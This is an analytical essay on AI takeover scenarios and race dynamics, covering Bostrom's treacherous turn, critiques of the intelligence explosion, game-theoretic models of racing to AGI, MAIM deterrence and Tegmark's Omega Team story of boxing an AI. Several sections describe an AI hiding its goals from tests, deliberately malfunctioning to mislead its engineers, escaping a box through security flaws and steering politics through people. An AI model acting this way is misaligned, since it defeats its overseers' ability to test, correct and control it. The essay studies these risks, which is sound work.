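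### What a six-month lead is worth

To estimate the gap between competing projects, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellite launches, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Such gaps are longer than a fast take-off and shorter than a slow one. He therefore thought it very unlikely that two projects would go through a fast take-off at once, and very likely that several would go through a slow one together, while either outcome was possible with a moderate take-off.

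But two projects can overlap and still end up very unequal. In Bostrom's example, a take-off lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The table below varies the length of the take-off but keeps the crossover three quarters of the way through. It assumes that capability grows a thousandfold in the final quarter, at a steady exponential rate.

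| Length of take-off | Position of the rival when the leader finishes | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | has almost six months to go before it starts | more than 1,000 times |
| 1 year | three months short of the crossover | more than 1,000 times |
| 2 years | just reaching the crossover | 1,000 times |
| 30 years | 29.5 years into its own take-off | 1.6 times |

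The thirty-year figure depends heavily on how progress is distributed over the take-off. If the final quarter follows Bostrom's third case, stretched over seven and a half years, most of the gain comes at the very end, and the same six-month lead puts the leader about 50 times ahead. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap between them grows when the first passes the top and speeds down the other side. A slow take-off therefore keeps projects close together only if progress doesn't accelerate sharply near the end.

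In every row, the rival finishes six months after the leader unless something stops it. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, a widening gap in capability does not lengthen the lead in time. The leader has six months to turn its ability into control of the world, or at least of its rivals. In the four-day case, the rival has no comparable AI for nearly all of that time, while in the thirty-year case it is nearly the leader's equal throughout. If decisive weapons or factories take longer than six months to build, even the four-day case may not produce a winner.

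The lead could also shrink or grow. Followers can copy the leader, and governments can tax, break up or seize a company that gets too far ahead. Bostrom thought imitation might become harder once the gap was wide, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. A project run by an AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

States would probably nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a take-off, and might steal or destroy one abroad, but Bostrom thought they might not notice in time. It had taken several determined physicists and a letter signed by Einstein to interest President Roosevelt in the atomic bomb. Later researchers modelled how projects behave when they know they are racing.

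### From advantage to singleton

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thought it might have been able to secure a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The US government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency with no great-power veto. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet side could easily be outvoted, and no singleton formed.

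Bostrom listed what holds people back in such a position. Most have diminishing returns to wealth and territory, so a state will not risk everything it has on a ten per cent chance of growing tenfold. Many follow moral rules or social roles instead of maximising anything. They are unsure what a seizure of power would lead to. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Conquest also costs money and kills people.

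An AI might have none of these restraints. It could value each additional galaxy as much as the last, see the consequences more clearly, and have no internal factions. A large enough technological lead would also let humans gain dominance with less harm. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, with no deaths and hardly any damage, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. If it did this to set up a fair world government, he was not sure that a convincing moral objection would remain.

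The four years of nuclear monopoly are the only real case here, and they count somewhat against Bostrom because the holder did not use its position. On his account, the enormous losses a nuclear war would bring and the other restraints on human organisations could explain this. Step 6 still depends on what an AI with particular goals would do. It is weaker if the AI obeys its developers, because then all the human restraints still apply except the prospect of heavy losses.

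### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's takeover story begins, like Yudkowsky's, with a seed AI that comes to improve itself rapidly. Once superintelligent, the AI prepares in secret, perhaps talking its keepers into giving it internet access or breaking out through a security flaw. It acts openly when nobody can stop it.

The secret preparation works only if the developers suspect nothing, and Bostrom explained why they might be unsuspecting. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. Its behaviour improves with each increase in intelligence, so the team releases it, with disastrous results.

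In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then, once strong enough, strikes without warning and pursues its real goals. The short article *Treacherous Turn* explains that an agent too weak to take what it wants does better by trading and cooperating. Above some threshold of power, it can take things by force and resist being switched off, so its behavior can change without any change in its goals.

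Passing a test is weak evidence that an AI has the intended goals if an AI with other goals could hide them. Suppose developers think their AI is equally likely to have the intended goals or other goals, and an AI with the intended goals passes their test 99 per cent of the time. If an AI with other goals were too simple to hide them and passed only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the developers' confidence that their AI has the intended goals from 50 to 91 per cent. If it knew what the test was for and passed 95 per cent of the time, a pass would raise their confidence only to 51 per cent. Repeating the test would help little if the AI behaved the same way each time.

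Bostrom described two versions that are harder to guard against than plain pretence. In the first, an AI that expects its developers to replace it with a similar system might not care about its own survival. It could malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it drew a false lesson and trusted its successor too much. In the second, an AI whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy behaves helpfully because it knows no better way to do so. Later it works out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. This AI passes its early tests honestly, so even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the danger.

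The argument that an AI would deliberately hide its aims from its developers assumes that it can recognise a test and deceive them competently before it is caught trying. A less capable AI might try this and do it badly, which would give the developers the kind of warning shot Carlsmith describes. The danger exists even in a take-off lasting years, but developers could then have many chances to catch a clumsy deceiver. If the take-off lasted days, the AI could become competent at deception between one test and the next.

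### Grace's doubts about the crossover

In the autumn of 2014 Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace (2014) broke the case for a fast or moderate take-off into ten steps and said she did not think it held. She thought its main weakness was in its account of the period before the crossover. The argument requires rapid progress in that period either to become explosive by itself or to bring the crossover close, and Bostrom gives little reason to expect either.

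Grace used Google as an example. If the company made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times faster, a feedback effect far too weak to notice. If Google's products instead did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10 per cent improvement would make the company almost 10 per cent more productive, and it would have reached the crossover. Grace found it hard to imagine any project supplying so many of its own inputs.

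An AI that can do research is a better candidate than a search engine, because it can replace a researcher instead of saving them a few minutes a day. Even then, the work it cannot do limits how fast the project runs. If AI does half of a project's work instantly, the project runs twice as fast. At 90 per cent it runs ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Bostrom's feedback therefore becomes strong only near complete automation, and a project could spend a long time approaching that point while its rivals did the same.

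Grace also questioned whether more effort reliably brings faster progress. She looked at renewable energy, where OECD funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis, and found surprisingly little connection between funding and several measures of technical progress. Some of those measures followed almost straight lines. This was a single example, though she chose it before seeing the results, and money is an imperfect measure of effort.

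A commenter on her post doubted that Bostrom's reserves of easy gains would last until AI reached human level. An AI that could benefit from reading the whole internet would probably have read most of it by then, and developers would already have bought any cheap hardware that helped. Someone replied that AIs below some level might be unable to use such resources at all, but admitted that this assumes a sudden jump in ability, which the reserves were supposed to explain.

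The following week's discussion covered step 5. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. One participant discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought the estimate was too high, because the team might only need to overpower the world's armies, or could steal what others produced.

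Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

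### Rising recalcitrance

Two later critics attacked step 2 directly. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise along with intelligence, as it would if an AI found the easy improvements first:

dI/dt = (a·I + b) ÷ (c·I + d)

Here a sets the AI's effort and b sets the effort from outsiders, while c and d set the recalcitrance. As intelligence (I) grows, b and d stop mattering and the rate settles at a ÷ c. Intelligence then grows by a fixed amount per month, as in the first row of the earlier table, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion.

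Benthall then argues that recalcitrance is high for prediction, on which almost every other skill depends. An agent that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence could improve only the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its prior (the beliefs it holds before seeing any data) or its data. Accuracy can increase only until the calculations are perfect, and speed is limited by the agent's hardware. The agent cannot intelligently improve its prior, because anything it learns comes from data. To get better data, it has to go out into the world. Self-modification alone therefore soon stops helping.

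Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom mentions it when he introduces the equation, and argues that a take-off could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that effort rose faster. Linear growth can also be quick. If a ÷ c is one human-level unit of intelligence per day, the AI is a thousand times above human level in under three years, which is a moderate take-off. Prediction has limits, but that doesn't mean human-level AI would be anywhere near them. An AI with money and internet access could also acquire hardware and data. Benthall's argument is strongest for an AI that has no outside access and can work only on its own code, and he did not claim that the argument was decisive.

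In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is so unusual that it needs exceptionally strong evidence. A 1960 model fitted to world population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth of this kind usually levels off as good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck holds up the rest, or resources run short. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

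He divides Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance into two groups. He accepts that more data and more hardware are plausible sources of improvement, but argues that nothing shows they would carry an AI all the way to superintelligence. He considers the single missing insight and the sudden switch to general reasoning to be possibilities without evidence, which amount to restating the hope of an explosion. His criticism of the missing insight seems right, because Bostrom showed only that it could happen.

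Thorstad's most specific objection concerns the falling recalcitrance in Bostrom's third case. Bostrom based this fall on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and assumed that roughly constant effort had sustained the doubling. According to an economic study Thorstad cites, a doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising for hardware, and even more for intelligence.

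The figures weaken Bostrom's argument less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. But each also added twice as many transistors as the one before. Bostrom's equation counts absolute gains, so recalcitrance still fell, though less steeply than he assumed. If AIs took over the research and twice the hardware supplied twice the effort, each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first took two years, the whole series would take less than five years, compared with four if ideas had not become harder to find.

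The key question is therefore whether doubling hardware yields more than 14 per cent more research. Thorstad doubts that it does, citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who raised the similar possibility that exponentially growing complexity might be a barrier to AI, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains.

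Bostrom's best reply is that extra hardware can run more AI researchers as well as smarter ones. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies, even if no copy is more intelligent. Copies may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment, but they would have to waste most of the extra capacity for the gain to fall below 14 per cent. However, the calculation ignores the delays in building chip factories and power stations, which more copies do not remove. If construction cannot keep pace, the doubling times stop getting shorter, no matter how many researchers there are.

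Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) addresses this bottleneck by separating three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves only software. The second adds better chip technology, and the third adds the rest of chip production. If software gains run out early, the other two loops could still accelerate, more gradually at first but eventually very fast. Forethought estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. On that estimate, growth would not hit those limits soon after AI reaches human level.

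The slower loops involve factories, suppliers and many companies, which makes it harder for one project to keep the gains to itself. Thorstad argues that if superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to react, so anyone who still expects a singleton needs a further argument. From 2018, critics and defenders of the scenario debated which of Bostrom's conclusions require a discontinuity.

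## 2016: Models of a race that only one developer can win

Bostrom estimated how far rivals might be behind the leading project, but he took each project's speed as given. A developer that fears losing can speed up by testing less. Suppose six more months of tests would cut the risk of a disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, and the nearest rival is three months behind. Running the tests would let the rival finish first. The developer would lose little if second place is worth almost as much as first, but if the first AGI gives its owner power over everyone else, that power would go to the rival, whose system may be no safer.

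Proponents of the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe expect the first superintelligence to produce technologies such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberweapons that disable retaliation, and defences that make other states' nuclear missiles useless. The winner could then shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Some proponents hope that a coalition of democracies will stay ahead, but they don't promise that it will. Even the winner's own institutions might not be safe, because an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the system could use it to overthrow the government.

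The doctrine now appears in US politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the conflict between speed and care into a small mathematical model, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. It works like this:

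- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

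The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's AI with its own, which is worth s × e, so the gain is ε·s·e/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, a loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

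s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e·n).

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the equilibrium level of safety is 0.5. If both start at 0.8, each wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.40. A team that cuts its safety to 0.7 wins 59.5 per cent of the time and raises its expected utility to about 0.42, which gives the other team the same reason to cut. They stop at 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected utility from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50 per cent.

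### The danger of knowing a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. In one version each team knows its own capability, and in another all of them know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
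| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak. In the second row, it sets its safety at half its capability, so a team at 1.8 chooses 0.9 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. The danger is therefore greatest when all the teams are weak.

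When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose two teams in the second row have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker one can reach a score of 1.3 by dropping all precautions, so the stronger one can keep a safety level of only 0.2 if it wants to stay in front, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If neither team had known its position, both would have taken full precautions and the same team would have won. The most capable team wins under all three conditions, so giving up safety never changes who wins.

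Lower enmity helps because the weaker team no longer wants to win whatever the risk. With e = 0.5, the leader in this example can keep its safety at 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to drop to 0.2, and its AI would then work only one time in five. The rival gains nothing from this, because the leader's AI would work two times in five and the rival values the leader's success half as much as its own.

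Although teams usually know something about their own strength, Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI researchers of the time were close to full ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. They also warned that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust one another and reach agreements. They favoured mergers and joint projects because more teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because five teams are rarely all weak.

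Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI projects, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also gives the teams no option to stay out of the race.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) objected that the earlier model leaves out why anyone would choose to race. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

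Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, and accelerating subtracts c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain before subtracting c is 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff when c is 10 and when it is 40.

| This country's choice | c = 10, rival at baseline | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 40, rival at baseline | c = 40, rival accelerates |
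|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 26 | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 44 | 20 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60. When c is 40, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable once both have settled on it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, and a country that doubts its rival will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared fear of catastrophe is not enough unless each side can verify what the other is doing.

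The paper also models a race in rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, in which case the countries collect smaller interim returns and the race continues. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, with c = 10 and p = 0.9, restraint is stable when its interim return exceeds that of accelerating alone by about 1.6 per round. With p = 0.5, the difference has to be 14. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI looks distant. If the countries can punish a defection by accelerating in every later round, and AGI is far enough off, restraint is stable as long as both earn more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration.

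The study takes much of the single-system scenario as given. It defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI and assumes that exactly one country will develop it first. It also assumes that both countries view the risks the same way, although much of the real dispute is about the size of c.

### Tan's "suicide region"

The finance researcher David Tan starts from a race that is already under way. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), each of two players must decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. The second player receives a share S of the value:

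leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys first when leading pays more than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

The size of the catastrophe, D, doesn't affect whether a player will deploy to avoid coming second. If I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 100 and S = 0, a player will do so once the AGI is worth 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value for that player only above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At V = 10, for example, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper boundary to 251.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike survives and the prospect of a worse war makes both sides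 more cautious.

Good intentions make the problem worse, because a developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. This added incentive equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of success. If the developer puts its own probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the incentive is 10 in the example, which is enough to justify deploying an AGI of no value. Tan infers that a smaller disaster along the way would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

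The cancellation is correct algebra, but it depends on the rival deploying at that moment if the first player doesn't. Let the chance of this be q, and count the outcome as zero if nobody deploys. At V = 10, leading is then better only if

7 > 20 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above 65 per cent. If D is 1,000, q has to be above 96.5 per cent. A worse catastrophe does deter a player who thinks the rival might wait.

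RAND's table shows the same effect. In the columns where the rival accelerates, c is subtracted from the payoffs of both choices, so accelerating is better by 24 whether c is 10 or 40. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries will begin to race, while he takes the rival's acceleration as the default.

The cancellation can also fail if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. If one accelerating country lowers each country's payoff by 40 but two lower it by 70, a country facing a racing rival gets −10 from racing and −4 from holding back, so it does better to hold back even when the rival is certain to race.

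### When second place has value

In *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing the benefits is equivalent to lowering e. For two teams with µ = 1, halving e removes the risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk only falls from 67 to 56 per cent if each team knows just its own capability, and from 67 to 42 per cent if each knows both. In RAND's example, where accelerating has a cost of c = 10, raising the value of second place from 20 to 80 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 24 to 6. Mutual restraint becomes stable because the gain is now less than the cost.

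Tan's players need far more. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the deployment threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. To close the suicide region, the follower's share has to reach

S* = (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D]

which is 48.8 per cent in the example. Since the catastrophe no longer weighs on the decision, even a small advantage from leading is enough to trigger deployment, and the split has to be almost equal.

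Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made beforehand to share the proceeds of AGI. But if AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can make the winner keep the agreement. The clause is easiest to enforce when winning does not bring such an advantage. Tan also suggests a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. This avoids the enforcement problem because the developer pays in advance. The deposit would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post it. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

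Coming second may also still be valuable without any agreement. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI companies cannot at present stop a capable state from stealing their models, so a follower with the skill to run and improve a stolen model could close much of the gap. Abraham and colleagues mention that the follower might do better than the leader by learning from the leader's efforts, which would remove the incentive to race.

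### The argument against racing

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to build AGI out of self-interest. This view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. The paper first grants these assumptions and argues that racing would still be a bad bet.

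Solving alignment would remove only some of the danger. An aligned AGI could still help a small group seize power or provoke a rival into a preventive war. Dealing with such risks takes laws, treaties and institutions, which can't be hurried the way research can. Racing also weakens safety research. Much of this research consists of tests for deciding when to stop, which are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

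The paper then changes the payoffs in steps. The numbers below are for one side and, as the paper stresses, only their order matters.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | Adding the risks of a race | Doubting that AGI brings dominance | Adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
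| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the last is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Most of the paper's argument concerns the two middle steps, but in the third column racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only in the last column, so the conclusion depends on cooperation being both possible and valuable.

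The obvious objection is that a rival may race anyway, in which case racing is better than holding back in every column. *Against racing to AGI* answers that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which starts racing makes others more likely to do so. It takes no position on what to do if a rival were certain to race. In 2025 it found little sign of a true race, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many developers were publishing their models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, q in Tan's example is well short of certainty, although an American programme to win whatever the consequences could raise it.

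### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI data company), proposes using threats of sabotage to discourage states from racing. The three argue that a state bidding for dominance endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI, so the rivals have good reason to sabotage the project first. They could degrade its training runs covertly, attack it through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. In the three writers' view, the threat of this would deter any state from making the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

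To keep it stable, they want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others see enough of what happens inside. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

In RAND's terms, sabotage raises x, the chance that the more careful country finishes first. With c = 10, and ignoring retaliation, raising x from 20 per cent to anything above 37.5 per cent would make mutual restraint stable, so sabotage would not have to work every time.

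Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that deterrence requires common knowledge, with each side believing that the other takes superintelligence seriously, will notice an attempt to build it and will act to stop it. States have often failed to act in clearer cases. North Korea, for example, correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would delay a project by more than a few months, and expects sabotage to get harder as AI takes over the work and error checking from people who could be recruited as saboteurs.

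*Against racing to AGI* adds that bombs cannot destroy an algorithm. As methods improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites, large data centres will matter less, so deterrence can delay AI but not stop it permanently. If defences against hacking also improve, missiles may be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. The paper takes no firm position on whether this is more dangerous than an open race, which also risks nuclear war, but it does find some value in the time deterrence could provide for safety work and negotiation.

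Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Deterrence is therefore weakest in the single-system scenario, where the take-off may be over before a rival notices that it has begun.

MAIM also needs the openness that increases the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Tan finds a similar problem with inspections. Early in a race, proof that a rival is years from deployment lets the leader take its time, but near the end, proof that the leader is almost finished gives the follower a reason to deploy whatever system it has. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that a follower that learns it is about to lose still has something to gain by waiting.

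## 2017: The Omega Team in Life 3.0 and the choice between using and confining a machine

A developer that expects others to sabotage or steal its AI has good reason to hide it. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) opens with a short story about a team that hides its AI, which the science magazine Nautilus also printed as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The story differs from the classic single-system scenario in that the developers make a long series of decisions about deployment rather than one. They face the same difficulty nearly every time, because the machine is useless to them unless its output leaves the server room, but anything that leaves might help the machine escape.

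### From Friday morning to Sunday night

The Omega Team is a small group inside a large company. Colleagues see the Omegas as dreamers who are decades away from AGI, but the team has nearly finished Prometheus, a system that can start improving itself. The Omegas keep quiet because they expect powerful governments to do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop the project or steal its code. They go ahead because, like many physicists on the Manhattan Project, they believe that someone less idealistic will otherwise get there first.

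The Omegas accept Good's argument about machines that design machines, so they have concentrated on making Prometheus good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse at the work than they are, but it does thousands of person-years of it in the time they take to finish an energy drink. By ten it has produced a better version of itself. By two in the afternoon, the fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks. After nightfall, the tenth version can do about half the types of task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework such as transcribing recordings and labelling images.

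Prometheus has no internet connection. It learns from a local copy of much of the web, and its only output is messages and documents sent to one computer that the team controls. Limiting a system's access and output this way is called confinement, or boxing. To earn money from piecework, the team has Prometheus write a small program for each type of task. These programs run inside a simulated computer, nicknamed Pandora's Box, on rented servers. For transcription, the box takes in one audio file and outputs one text file. The team then wipes the box's memory and reinstalls the program, so that the program learns nothing from one job to the next.

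Each dollar spent on computing brings in a little over two, and customers pay after about eight hours. Tegmark puts the return at 9 per cent an hour, which is consistent:

1.09^8 = 1.99 and 1.09^24 = 7.9

The money doubles every eight hours, so it grows about eightfold in a day. The team limits its earnings to roughly $1 million a day, because earning more would attract attention. It could reach that level by Sunday if it started with about $21,000 on Friday evening. Four doublings would turn that into $333,000, which yields $1 million a day if it doubles three times and the team withdraws the gains each time.

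### Why the team gives up games

Computer games look like the obvious next product. The Omegas expect to turn $1 million of computing into $250 million in eight days, spending one day making a game and seven selling it. Their money would double about eight times, growing by about 3 per cent an hour. By making more games every day, they could soon earn $10 billion.

The team's security specialist talks them out of selling computer games. A game needs full access to the customer's computer, so they can't run it in a box with one input and one output. None of them could fully understand a complicated program that Prometheus had written, and it might spread itself across the internet. The team rules out other commercial software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, for the same reason.

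The Omega Team chooses films because a film is not a program and the team can watch it before releasing it. Prometheus makes an animated feature by Sunday night, and the team's media site opens the following Friday. The site earns $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months.

These figures give a rough idea of how much confinement slowed the team's growth. Growing from $10 million to $100 million in two months means doubling about every 18 days, whereas the team expected games to double its money daily. The games business would also have slowed as it ran out of customers, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But when Tegmark later imagines Prometheus escaping, its first big business is games, and it takes over the world much faster than the Omegas do.

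### From inventions to world rule

Prometheus next works out how to build better computer hardware. The team won't let it control robotic factories, so they hire engineers at several sites and send them Prometheus's designs, disguised as reports from colleagues elsewhere. Within two years the engineers are making hardware far better than anyone else's, which the team reserves for Prometheus. Tegmark assumes Prometheus already knows what will work, so the main delay is teaching people to build it. Luuk's point about slow experiments applies here, because a machine that still had to find out what works would take longer.

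Meanwhile, companies that the team secretly owns sell new batteries, solar panels and robots. Within a year of the launch, the team opens free news channels, which it deliberately runs at a loss, and earns trust through good reporting. About a year later, it starts using the channels to persuade people, calming old conflicts and building support for democracy, free trade, open borders, socially responsible companies, and cuts in taxes, social services and military spending. Most of these policies weaken governments. Parties that adopt them win landslides with candidates whom Prometheus has selected. An alliance of the team's companies takes over schools, healthcare and infrastructure until its budget far exceeds those of all governments combined.

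Confinement protects the team less as Prometheus takes on broader tasks. A box can ensure that a transcription program produces only text, but it can't ensure that a plan to run hundreds of companies, or advice about which politicians to bribe, is safe to follow. The danger lies in consequences that Prometheus can predict and the team can't. By the time it is choosing candidates for office, Prometheus is acting on the world through people. If its goals differed from the team's, it could pursue its own through the plan without breaking out.

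### Secrecy and consent

Most people in the story do well, and say so in polls. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world's people earned about 4 per cent of world income, so doubling their incomes would cost only the equivalent of another 4 per cent. The takeover also involves elections, and far less violence than conquest would. But the voters have never heard of the Omegas, so they never agree to be governed by them. They don't know that one group owns rival news channels, picks the candidates and pays for the local school. Coups and uprisings remove the few rulers who hold out.

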